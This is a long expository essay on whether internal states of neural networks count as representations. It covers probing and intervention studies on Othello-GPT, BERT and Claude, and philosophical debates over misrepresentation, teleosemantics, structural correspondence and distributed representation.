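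Black plays on odd-numbered moves, so a disc is black if it is "mine" on an odd move or "yours" on an even one. This has the same structure as "plural or past but not both", which no linear probe can read from the two-unit layer. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to predict "mine", "yours" or "empty", the probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, whereas for colour the best linear probe reached 75.0 per cent and the best non-linear one 98.7 per cent.

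The new directions also made editing simpler. To change the owner of a disc, the researchers added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activation vector in every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the older method and 2.72 with no edit. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc from the internal board and left 0.02 errors.

The success of the original edits could not show whether the model encoded discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours", because changing a disc's colour at any given move also changes which player it belongs to. The linear format favours the "mine" and "yours" encoding, as does the finding that some attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the sequence, attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

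Nanda and colleagues also found that the model sometimes has other ways to make a prediction besides using the board state. They compared the earliest layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the model's leading predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end. They suggest that the model may have simpler methods for a nearly full board, where most empty squares are legal moves. But editing the model's board state in late positions still worked, with an average of 0.112 errors. The model may therefore combine several methods, and an edit can show that one of them matters without ruling out the others.

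### A board model or a collection of local rules

Researchers still disagree about how Othello-GPT computes the board state. Interim results from a 2024 attempt to reverse-engineer the network suggest that it applies many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. The strength of its internal board representation also rises and falls repeatedly across layers. The researchers could not exclude a single general algorithm alongside these rules, but their best guess was that the model has only heuristics.

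In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, to predict Othello moves. All of them reached up to 99 per cent accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, and they learned very similar board features. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence than earlier experiments had provided that such models form an internal model of the board.

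The two findings are compatible. A collection of local rules can produce an accurate board state, and later layers can use that state however it was computed. Similar features across seven models suggest that the task favours a code for the board, but this is evidence about what the models contain. Harding's condition depends on whether later layers use the board state, which the editing experiments test more directly. How the model computes the board matters more for whether the state would stay accurate in unusual positions, where local rules might fail.

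### Information that can be decoded but is not used

Before the Othello experiments, Elazar and colleagues (2021) developed amnesic probing to test whether BERT used the linguistic properties that probes could decode from it. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until linear probes no longer worked. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, since deleting a large part of any activation vector is likely to make predictions somewhat worse.

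How accurately a probe could decode a property was a poor guide to how much BERT depended on it. For example, probes could identify the boundaries of phrases, but removing this information had almost no effect on BERT's predictions. However, non-linear probes can sometimes recover a property after the removal procedure, so BERT might still have had access to it in another format. Where removal does cause harm, the procedure may have damaged other properties that share the same directions.

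*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, shows this contrast within a single language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers computed a direction in each layer that shows how activity there tends to affect the model's chance of producing that word, now or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts so that the direction would not depend on any one context. They call the result, a kind of probe, the Jacobian lens.

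To swap two concepts, they measured the activity along the two words' directions, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the vector alone. In the two-unit layer, swapping "plural" and "past" this way would turn "are" (plural 1, past 0) into "was" (plural 0, past 1).

The researchers gave the model passages in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish, and set it four tasks: name the language, answer a question that depended on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched language partway through. The lens showed the language's name at similar rates in all four. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French". Across eight passages, the model's answers on the first two tasks changed in essentially every trial. For instance, it said "French" and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But its continuations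 stayed in fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a change of language.

The model must have had some information about the language to continue in Spanish, but the experiment shows only that it did not rely on this particular state to do so. Whether a network uses a state therefore depends on the task, as Harding's definition requires. A network may hold the same information in several places and use each for different tasks.

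### Many later processes reading one state

The same study provides another kind of evidence that the network uses a state, which is the number of later processes that respond to it. If an edit changes only one answer, the edited direction might simply push the model towards a particular word. This is less plausible if the same edit changes many answers, each in the way its question requires.

The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, its language and its continent. In each case the model gave the answer for China. They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words in 192 trials across sixteen functions. The swap made the predicted answer the model's top choice in 76 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It failed most often when the original concept had appeared only weakly in the lens before the edit. It worked best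 for countries and poorly for number words.

The edits also affected reasoning steps that the model didn't write out. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6. Swaps like this succeeded 70 per cent of the time in a set of 50 similar prompts. This could be because the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8". To test this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer itself. The concept swap took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17 per cent of its depth, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had computed the answer.

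The model's weights also suggest that the network uses the information. In the middle layers, the next block of units amplified the lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but amplified the outputs of individual units no more strongly than random directions.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* therefore supports the claim that the model uses the information, at least for concepts such as countries. The support is partial because nearly half the trials failed even at double strength. The surprising result is that a single edit produces different and appropriate answers to different questions. Some change in the model's words was expected, since the researchers chose the lens directions for their average effect on those words.

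### Edits that work through a dormant pathway

An edit can produce exactly the predicted output and still mislead. In another hypothetical layer with two units, unit 1 is 1 for plural nouns and 0 for singular ones, but no later layer uses it. Unit 2 is always 0 in normal operation, but raising it would make later layers produce a plural verb. Neither unit normally helps determine the verb, so the network must get its information about number from somewhere else.

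Now a researcher swaps activity from a plural noun, (1, 0), into a singular one, (0, 0), along the direction (1, 1). The difference between the two vectors is (1, 0), and its component along the direction is (0.5, 0.5). The swap therefore raises unit 2 to 0.5, and the model switches to a plural verb. The information came from unit 1, which the network ignores, and the effect came through unit 2, which is normally silent. Swapping either unit alone would have changed nothing, but the researcher might wrongly conclude that the direction (1, 1) carries the network's representation of number.

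Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this possibility, which they called an interpretability illusion, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* and gave examples from real language models. The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect on the output, since the search may find such a combination.

Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion was too broad. When a network spreads a property over many units, even a good explanation may involve a direction with one part that later layers ignore and another that has an effect only in combination. They also argued that the examples in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

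The two-unit case is still a real failure of Harding's test, because the vector (0.5, 0.5) never occurs naturally. She warns that an intervention may push activity far from its usual values and produce strange behaviour. To detect this, researchers can check whether the part of the direction that later layers read also varies with the property in normal operation. In the example, unit 2 does not vary at all. In Othello-GPT, edits to impossible boards succeeded, which shows that an unnatural state can still have orderly effects. Unusual activity is therefore a reason to investigate an edit, but it does not refute it.

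### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

An edit that works on one set of prompts may fail on another. Joshi and colleagues give the example of changing a state so that a model refuses harmful requests. Success shows that changing this state changes refusals under the tested conditions, but not that the state is the mechanism of refusal or that the edit would work against new ways of tricking the model. They cite cases in which a direction predicted a concept well but adding it to the activity did not reliably change behaviour, and others in which a set of components that seemed responsible for a behaviour proved fragile on different inputs.

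Generalisation is a stricter test because the state has to keep its role when the inputs change. Many mechanisms could explain an effect on a narrow set of prompts, and new inputs can distinguish between them. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with variables in a proposed algorithm and looked for states in the model that played the same causal roles, an approach known as causal abstraction. They then used those states to predict whether the model would answer correctly on tasks such as manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. On unfamiliar kinds of input, these predictions were better than ones based on features chosen without regard to their causal role. We would have little reason to expect this advantage if the states had affected the original outputs only by accident.

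In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested how trained models generalise from small amounts of data on a new task. A model that has learned the laws behind its training data should generalise in line with those laws. One model accurately predicted planets' orbits, but when the researchers adapted it to new physics tasks, it did not apply Newton's mechanics.

They found a similar gap in Othello. When they trained models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions contained mistakes, but the incorrect boards often allowed the same next moves as the true ones. The earlier editing experiments measured success by legal moves, so they could not detect errors in the board that left those moves unchanged. They are good evidence that Othello-GPT uses its board state to choose legal moves, but much weaker evidence that it has a general model of the board that it could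 use for anything else.

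## What it takes for an internal state to be wrong about something

When Vafa and colleagues trained models to reconstruct an Othello board, they could call a reconstruction wrong because they had set the task and knew the true position. Internal states that arise during training are harder to judge. Nobody trained Othello-GPT to track the board, so it isn't obvious what would make its activity mistaken rather than just different from what a researcher expected. Harding's third condition, that a representation must be able to misrepresent, depends on there being such a difference.

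### Why many philosophers require the possibility of error

Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke. Smoke from a concert machine carries no information about a fire, but it isn't mistaken. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) defines information as whatever someone can learn from the causal history of an event or object, so information is always true. On the paper's account, a representation is meant to represent something and can be false. A weather map that shows rain over a dry city still represents rain there, but falsely.

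Error also helps explain behavior. Baker and colleagues imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering their eyes. At first, this person reaches left for objects on the right, and the natural explanation is that their visual system misrepresents where things are. But their visual activity carries as much information about location as anyone else's, because each location still produces its own pattern. Mutual information depends only on how well the patterns distinguish the locations, so swapping two patterns doesn't change it. Similarly, if the vectors for singular and plural words in the two-unit layer were swapped, the layer would still carry 1 bit of information about number, but the later layers would produce the wrong verb every time.

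### The disjunction problem

Suppose a unit in an image-recognition network is active for dogs and for foxes photographed at dusk. We could say that the unit represents dogs and is wrong about these foxes, or that it represents "dog or fox at dusk" and is always right. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between these descriptions the disjunction problem, because the second content joins two alternatives with "or". Jerry Fodor made it a central difficulty for theories that derive content from information.

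Correlation alone gives the wrong account of what the unit represents. If the unit is active for 100 pictures, 90 of dogs and 10 of foxes at dusk, its activity indicates a dog with probability 0.9 and "dog or fox at dusk" with probability 1. If states represent whatever they indicate most reliably, the unit therefore represents "dog or fox at dusk". Testing it on more pictures doesn't help, because each new exception can be added to the disjunction, so the unit never counts as mistaken.

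In 1981, Fred Dretske proposed that a state gets its content during a learning period. If only dogs activated a unit while it was learning, the unit represents dogs, and its later responses to foxes are errors. Fodor objected that a fox at dusk would also have activated the unit if one had appeared during the learning period. The absence of foxes seems accidental, and it is hard to see why it should determine what the unit represents.

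In machine learning, the learning period has definite limits and researchers can inspect what happened in it. If the training set contained no foxes, Fodor's objection applies. But suppose it contained foxes labelled "not a dog". Whenever the unit responded to a fox and pushed the output towards "dog", the training procedure adjusted the network's weights to make this less likely. That is a reason to treat the remaining responses to foxes as errors. If the labellers had marked every fox at dusk as a dog, the same reasoning would favour the disjunction "dog or fox at dusk".

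### A coffee feature that responds to coffins

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes a similar problem in a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B. It examined directions that sparse autoencoders had found in the model. A second language model had labelled each direction by summarising texts on which it was active. One direction, in layer 29 of 32, had the label "references to coffee" but was active on "coffin" as well as "coffee shop".

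If the label is correct, the model might be mistaking coffins for coffee. But the direction might instead represent "coffee or coffin", or just the letters "coff", and in either case the model would not be making a mistake.

The researchers gave the model an unfinished sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. Normally, the model continued with "coffin". When the researchers strongly suppressed the direction, the model used related words such as "casket" instead. Its continuations still fit a burial, and it lost only its tendency to produce "coffin". This result fits a direction that represents the letters "coff" better than one that represents either coffee or coffins. If the direction represented coffee and was wrong about coffins, we would expect its activity to make later layers process the funeral as related to a drink, perhaps by raising the probability of "cup" or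 "espresso".

Similarly, a direction labelled as being about Morocco was also active on "morsel" and "morals", and steering it affected words containing "mor" in general. However, another coffee direction, in layer 18, responded to coffee terms in English, German and Japanese. A shared string of letters can't explain that, so it is much more plausible that this direction represents coffee.

The clearest mistake in the coffin case is in the label, which an outside model inferred from a sample of texts. The network's internal state may have been right about the letters. The experiment also does not settle what the direction represents. It could indicate that the model has just read "coff" or that it is about to write "coff", and suppressing the direction might remove "coffin" from the output in either case.

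### Ramsey's job description challenge

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argued that anyone who calls an internal state a representation must explain what job the state does and why doing that job amounts to representing. He called this the job description challenge, and it comes before the question of which content the state has. The challenge is easy to meet for a street map. A driver consults the map in place of the streets, and the map is useful because it stands in for them.

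Ramsey argued that detectors, or receptors, fail the challenge. By these he meant states that reliably respond to some condition and cause a suitable reaction. For example, a gun's firing pin reliably moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement sets off the cartridge. The pin carries information about the trigger, and the gun depends on it to fire. But an engineer can explain everything the pin does by treating it only as a causal relay, without saying that it represents the trigger.

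The firing pin seems to meet Harding's first two conditions. Someone could predict the trigger's position from the pin's, and holding the pin still would stop the gun from firing. A unit that becomes active for plural nouns and makes plural verbs more likely may play much the same role. This is a serious problem for any account that tries to explain representation in terms of information and use alone.

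Giving an internal state a function doesn't obviously explain how it can be wrong about something. A gun's firing pin is supposed to strike the cartridge only when someone pulls the trigger. If the pin slips and the gun goes off by accident, the pin has malfunctioned, but it would be odd to say that it falsely represented that someone had pulled the trigger. Hearts and pumps can also malfunction without representing anything falsely. A theory that grounds error in function must explain why the failure of some states is also a failure to match the facts.

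### Causal mediators

Krakauer and Ramsey direct their argument about causal mediators at neuroscience. Neuroscientists usually support the claim that neurons represent something by showing that the neurons respond to it reliably, and Pohl and colleagues have recently used information theory to formalize this kind of evidence. In *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation*, Krakauer and Ramsey reply that this framework repeats common mistakes, and that what researchers usually present as evidence for neural representations is not evidence for them. They accept that there are cognitive representations at higher levels of analysis, but doubt that anyone has given good evidence for assigning this role to neural states.

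The argument carries over to artificial networks. Probes and interventions can establish a causal chain from a plural noun through a layer to a plural verb, which shows that the layer's state is a causal mediator. If someone claims that the state also represents plurality, it is fair to ask what further observation that claim predicts.

Yetman replies with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a squirrel reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. The squirrel takes different routes and overcomes different obstacles, so an explanation in terms of muscles and neurons would differ each time. If the squirrel represents its goal and the space around it, one explanation covers all these cases. For Yetman, the purpose of talking about representations is to explain such robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that would survive small changes in circumstances.

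A purely causal description of the swap of "France" for "China" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 could list its effects on different questions after they were observed. Saying that the state represents China also lets us predict the effect on a question nobody has asked yet. A firing pin has only one effect, so saying that it represents the trigger doesn't let us predict any others.

Yetman also cites an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3 sixty pairs of colour names and numerical colour codes, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The correct name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time. They then rotated the whole set, so that every name had a new code but the relations between the colours stayed the same. The model could hardly have memorised these pairs, yet it scored 36 per cent. With randomly shuffled pairs, it scored 13 per cent. Yetman concludes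 that the model had learned something about the structure of colour space, because a stored table of names and codes would have been useless after the rotation.

A deflationist can accept that descriptions like these are useful and still treat the content as the researcher's interpretation. Their usefulness is harder to dismiss if they also explain the model's mistakes. Suppose a sentence uses "waltzes" as a noun, but BERT's state for the word matches its usual state for verbs, and changing it to the usual state for nouns corrects the model's verdict on the sentence. Every part of the network worked normally, but the verdict was wrong because one state didn't fit the sentence. A causal description can trace how the wrong verdict came about, but it doesn't supply the standard needed to call the state itself wrong.

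### Functions from training

Teleosemantic theories take this standard from a state's function. Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution kept them because of this, so their function is to detect edges. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it has failed to perform its function, and its content is false. This also reduces the disjunction problem. Frogs snap at small black flying things, including pellets that an experimenter throws. But the habit persisted because most such things were flies, which are nutritious, so a frog that catches a pellet has made a mistake.

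Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply this approach to large language models, which learn from text and never encounter most of what they write about. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. For a model's states to have meaning of their own, they must connect with things in the world as well as with one another.
2. Such a connection requires causal relations through which a state carries information about something, and a history of selection or learning that gives it a function.
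3. Language models stand in the right causal relations to the world through the people who wrote their training text.
4. Some kinds of training give models functions that they can fulfil only if their outputs fit the facts.
5. So at least some language models can have states that are about the world and can be wrong about it.

Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary could look up one unknown word after another without ever finding out what any of them refers to. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that linking words to images doesn't solve this old puzzle, because it only connects one kind of representation to another. They imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The model would have rich links between words, sights and movements, but it would have learned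 them all from recordings, without dealing with the things themselves, so adding cameras to a model is not enough to solve the puzzle.

For the second step, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on what they describe as broad agreement among philosophers of cognitive science. The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* explicitly derives two conditions from teleosemantic theories. A reader who rejects these theories, perhaps because of the firing pin example, has no reason to accept the rest of the argument.

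The third step compares models with people who learn from testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still refer to it because their use of the term goes back through a chain of speakers to people who have handled it. A language model may be another link in this chain.

In the fourth step, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. The proximate function is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They don't think this function is enough, because it concerns only text. Ultimate functions are the broader goals that a model achieves by predicting tokens. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers by criteria such as honesty, a second network learns to predict these rankings, and the model is trained to produce answers that this network scores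 highly. If truth affects which answers people prefer, it also affects which of the model's habits training preserves, and a false answer is a failure by the standard that shaped the model. The model doesn't have to succeed often, just as an animal that flees from many harmless shadows can still have states whose function is to detect predators.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that a model could acquire such functions from examples in its prompt, or even from ordinary prediction when the text describes a game. To predict the moves in Othello records efficiently, a model may have to learn the rules, and so might acquire the function of predicting legal moves. This function could determine what counts as an error in Othello-GPT, though perhaps not as researchers expect. If one square in the model's internal board is wrong but its predictions are unaffected, the function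 gives no reason to call the state false. The state's content might be no more specific than "a position with these legal moves".

### Predicting words, pleasing raters and tracking facts

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the objection that language models do not represent the world because they are trained only to predict the next word. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, shows that whether a model's answer is wrong depends on which function we assign to the model. Suppose that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but for a while most people don't hear about it and keep writing "Warsaw". A model that has not been retrained also answers "Warsaw". The same internal activity produces a wrong answer if the model's function is to name the capital, but a right one if its function is to predict what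 people will probably write.

Williams looks for the answer in the model's training history and reaches a similar conclusion to Coelho Mollo and Millière. Prediction training reinforces probable continuations even when they are false. Feedback from human raters does select against false answers because they are false, at least when the raters notice.

That last condition is a problem because the training signal consists of the raters' preferences. If most raters believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would reward "Sydney", and if the model's function is to please raters, that answer succeeds. The frog example partly answers this objection. The frog's eyes detect only dark moving shapes, but snapping at them persisted because some were flies. Similarly, the model receives only preferences, but raters may have preferred one answer to another because it was true. This defence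 works only for questions on which the raters' judgements followed the facts, not for those on which they shared a mistake or rewarded confident prose. A model could therefore have the function of being truthful about some subjects and of sounding convincing about others.

Even if a model has the function of answering truthfully, that doesn't determine the function of a particular direction in one of its layers. Raters judge whole answers, so their judgments don't establish whether a direction represents plural nouns, the letters "-re" or something else that contributes to true answers. Human feedback also comes after prediction has already shaped much of the network. If a direction existed before the feedback, one would have to show that the later training kept or changed it because of its connection with the facts.

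The same gap makes it hard to say whether a state is about dogs or about the word "dog". People who write about dogs have usually seen some, so the model's activity on the word carries information about the animals, but it carries information about the word more directly. Williams points out that people constantly use words in the absence of what they refer to, for example when they discuss the past, mere possibilities or fiction. The comparison with uranium explains how a word learned from others can refer to something the speaker has never encountered, but it doesn't show that the state a model forms in response to the word refers to the same thing.

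Interventions also may not show whether a model represents facts about ants or only which words tend to go with "ant". When an intervention replaced "spider" with "ant", Claude gave a new number of legs. A model that had learned only the word associations would have given the same answer.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument achieves if it leaves open whether language models understand anything. They do leave this open, and they deny that grounded states are likely to be sufficient for understanding. Their conclusion can still matter for explanation, because a system that understands nothing could have a state that is wrong about Poland's capital, and that state could explain a false answer.

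### Structural correspondence

An internal state may also get its content the way a map does. A map of Poland represents the country partly because the distances between its marks match the distances between the towns. Williams defines such a match, called a structural correspondence, as a pairing of internal states with external things in which relations among the states preserve the pattern of relations among the things. The internal and external relations can be of different kinds. In a rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to be active together, so joint activity corresponds to closeness in space.

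The two-unit layer has a simple structure of this kind. The steps from "is" to "are" and from "was" to "were" are both (1, 1), so equal steps correspond to the same grammatical change. Researchers have found similar patterns in real models. In BERT and two related models, for instance, similarities between activation vectors for colour terms correspond modestly to perceived similarities between the colours.

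A correspondence alone proves very little, because almost any two structures correspond under some pairing. Distances between points in a frog's neural activity might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. For a correspondence to give a state content, Williams requires that the system exploit it, and he divides this into two conditions:

- **Causal sensitivity:** the relations among the internal states must affect later processing. If neurons differed slightly in colour, their hues might correspond to something outside, but nothing in the brain responds to the hue of a neuron.
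- **Success relevance:** how well the system performs its task must depend on how closely the internal structure matches the external one. This rules out the asteroids, which have nothing to do with the frog's success in catching flies.

The second condition also provides a standard of error. A map that places Kraków north of Warsaw is inaccurate as a map of Poland, but it might be perfect as a map of an imaginary country. The task determines which structure the internal one has to match, so applying this account to language models also requires knowing what they are for. But the account has an advantage over theories based on detectors, because Ramsey himself accepts that maps and models can meet the job description challenge.

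As evidence of causal sensitivity, Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024). They extracted a vector that a model added to its activity when it moved from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and inserted it while the model was processing other countries. This often turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", or at least made the right capital more likely, but it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. Williams considers this suggestive evidence that later layers respond to one particular relation between vectors. Separate tests are needed to show whether they also respond to other relations, such as distance.

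Evidence for success relevance is weaker, because facts about the world and facts about language usually have similar structures. A model's colour space might match perceived colours only because it matches the way people use colour words. The rotated colour codes don't distinguish between these explanations, because the rotation preserves both structures.

Chen and colleagues (2023) came closer to the test Williams wants. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from two language models, then pushed the models' activity away from the values the probes associated with the correct location. The models became much worse at naming the country a city is in. Pushing the activity towards the correct values helped only slightly.

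Williams finds two things missing from the study by Chen and colleagues. First, they scored the models on geographical truth, but neither model had received human feedback, so by his account their success consisted in predicting probable words. Second, they manipulated only the correspondence with real locations. To show that the models exploit that correspondence, researchers would have to compare it with the correspondence to patterns in text. The two sometimes differ. For example, "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital. Researchers could therefore adjust a layer to match the true capitals more closely, adjust it separately to match the word statistics, and see which change improves performance more.

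Knowing that a model was trained only on prediction doesn't tell us what the result will be. The model might use the true capitals as an intermediate step. For example, to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the correct answer and then change it. But it might also work directly from the statistics, without that step.

### Whether error belongs among the conditions

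Harding includes the possibility of misrepresentation among the conditions for identifying representations, because representations are supposed to explain why a system succeeds, and misrepresentations why it fails. Yetman points out that the same representation can lead to either result, depending on how the system uses it. Someone with a perfect map of Toronto will reliably get lost if they hold it the wrong way round. A driver who stays on the highways will do just as well with a map that gets only the highways right. Since accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure, Yetman sees no need for this condition. He adds that knowledge can't be false but is presumably still a kind of representation.

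These examples show that behaviour is an unreliable guide to accuracy, but not that a representation could lack accuracy conditions altogether. Yetman describes the second map as mostly wrong, and it can be wrong only if there is something it is supposed to match. His conditions also mention behaviour related to a particular feature, which presupposes that the feature has already been identified. Yetman deliberately takes no position on whether language models represent the world or only text. His account can therefore identify states that function as representations without solving the disjunction problem, which an account of error has to solve.

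Harding and Yetman also disagree about tasks. Harding specifies what a state represents relative to one task, whereas Yetman thinks that a map of Toronto should help to explain journeys between any two points in the city. Williams objects instead that Harding simply stipulates the task. If a researcher decides that BERT's task is to judge grammar, then BERT's state for "waltzes" is wrong by the researcher's standard. That may be enough to find and repair faults, but it makes the error depend on someone's choice, and a realist wants a standard that would apply even if nobody had studied the network.

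Poth and Schuster hold that representation in AI is a different kind of notion from representation in cognitive science. If so, researchers who report that a layer represents plural may not need to explain how that representation could be wrong. But they then could not use "represents" as Harding does when she traces BERT's output for "waltzes" to an internal state that was wrong.

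## Whether a pattern spread over many units can be one representation

To trace BERT's mistake over "waltzes" to one internal state, a researcher has to separate that state from the rest of the layer's activity. This would be simple if BERT reserved one unit for verbs, but in most networks each unit helps encode many properties. Some philosophers have argued that a pattern over such units can't be a representation in its own right.

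### Local, spread-out and distributed representation

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the standard definitions of local and distributed representation. A local representation uses one unit for each thing, whereas a distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

A representation must meet both halves of the second definition to be distributed. If a network used two identical units for "plural" and two others for "past", each property would be spread over more than one unit, but the representation would not be distributed because each unit would represent only one property. The two-unit layer described earlier is distributed because both units contribute to both properties. The table compares the three schemes.

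| Scheme | "are" | "was" | "were" | Effect of losing unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | number is lost, tense survives |
| Spread out | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | number and tense survive |
| Distributed | (1, 1) | (1, -1) | (2, 0) | "is" and "were" look the same |

LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* describes how the philosopher Tim van Gelder reviewed the definitions of distributed representation in use by 1991. He thought being spread out was too weak a criterion. A mental image may extend over a large area of the visual cortex, but each part of that area can still represent its own part of the scene. He proposed that a representation is distributed when the same resources represent several contents at once. Distribution is then a matter of degree, since two contents may share all their units or only a few. In his thesis,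 *Distributed Representation*, a single point in the space of possible states represents many contents simultaneously. The vector for "were" does this on a small scale by representing both "plural" and "past".

A unit in a distributed representation may also have a local role. In the two-unit layer, for example, unit 1 counts how many of the two properties a word has, so it is both a local representation of that count and part of a distributed representation of number. Course slides from the University of Toronto compare "distributed" with "moving" because whether a representation is distributed depends on which contents one relates to which units.

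### Three features in two units

Van Gelder called any such sharing "superposition". In the narrower sense used earlier, the two-unit layer is distributed but not in superposition, because it has only two features and their directions don't overlap.

Suppose instead that a layer of two units stores three features, A, B and C, with directions of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart: A is (1, 0), B is (-0.5, 0.87) and C is (-0.5, -0.87). A later unit reads a feature by multiplying the activation vector by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. The cosine of 120 degrees is -0.5, so when A is active at 1, the readings for B and C are both -0.5, although neither is active. A threshold that sets negative readings to zero removes this interference.

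| Active features | Readings of A, B and C | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | 1, -0.5, -0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 1 | 0.5, 0.5, -1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 0.4 | 0.8, -0.1, -0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| A, B and C at 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when one feature is active at a time. When two features are equally active, the readings show the right two but at half their strength. A feature less than half as strong as another disappears, and when all three are equally active, the readings are the same as when none are. A note from Anthropic describes a related trade-off between superposition and composition. Composition means building a state out of several independent features, as "plural" and "past" make up "were". It benefits from many features being active together, which is when superposition causes the most interference.

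The same overlap affects interventions. Adding C to a layer in which only A is active lowers A's reading from 1 to 0.5. Three features in two units therefore can't all vary independently, although each can have its own effect when it is the only one of the three in the input.

### The argument against distributed vehicles

The case against treating a distributed pattern as a vehicle has roughly four steps:

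1. A representation can explain what a system does only if it is a distinct part of the system, with effects of its own.
2. The parts of a layer are its units and connections, and in a distributed representation these serve many contents at once.
3. So no part of the layer has effects that belong to one content.
4. Researchers can write the layer's activity as a sum of patterns, one for each content, but those patterns exist only in their description.

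The vector for "were", (2, 0), is the sum of (1, 1) for "plural" and (1, -1) for "past". It is also the sum of (2, 1) and (0, -1), and of infinitely many other pairs, so the values of the units alone don't determine the pair.

### Which stored belief is active

Ramsey, Stich and Garon applied this reasoning to memory in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). Common sense treats beliefs as separate items. Someone can gain or lose one belief while keeping the others, and one belief can cause an action while another plays no part. For example, someone might believe that going to the office would let them see a colleague and also let them collect a letter, but go only because of the letter.

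Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained a small network, with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, to judge whether sixteen propositions, such as "dogs have fur", were true. The same weights stored all sixteen judgments, so they argued that it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition was at work when the network gave an answer. They then trained another network on the same propositions plus one more. All its weights differed from the first network's, and they could find nothing in the two sets of weights that corresponded to the propositions both networks had learned. They concluded that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs of the kind common sense describes.

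Hinton and colleagues had already accepted part of this view. They wrote that inactive patterns in a distributed memory "do not exist anywhere" and that the connections only make it possible to recreate them. But they also held that a pattern has causal effects when it is active, and that learning works by changing those effects.

In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Suppose its pattern for chimpanzees is (1, 1, 1, 0) and its pattern for gorillas is (1, 1, 0, 1), where the first two units are active for all apes. The network learns the fact by giving each of the three active units a connection of one third to an output for "likes onions". Chimpanzees then produce an output of 1, and gorillas an output of two thirds, although the network has learned nothing about gorillas. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the connections from the two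 shared units weaken, and the fact about chimpanzees comes to depend on the third unit. The network generalises in this way because the patterns overlap.

An obvious reply to Ramsey and colleagues is that a belief could be a pattern of activity instead of a set of weights. They anticipated this and objected that a pattern of activity lasts a moment, while a belief can last for years. That is a reasonable objection to equating the two, but it limits their argument to stored beliefs, and the claim that a layer represents "plural" concerns its current activity. One can also question the premise that common sense takes beliefs to be stored separately. People attributed beliefs to one another long before anyone had a theory of how the brain stores them, so it is far from clear that ordinary talk of beliefs requires this.

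### Constituents of a tensor product

A second form of the argument does concern current activity. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". They called this systematicity and explained it by supposing that both thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements. They argued that networks whose states lacked such parts could not explain systematicity.

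If the patterns for chimpanzees and onions use the same units, a network cannot easily hold both at once and keep them apart. Hinton and colleagues suggested using one group of units for whoever does the liking and another for whatever they like. Paul Smolensky's more general method, the tensor product, multiplies each entry in a vector for a thing by each entry in a vector for its role.

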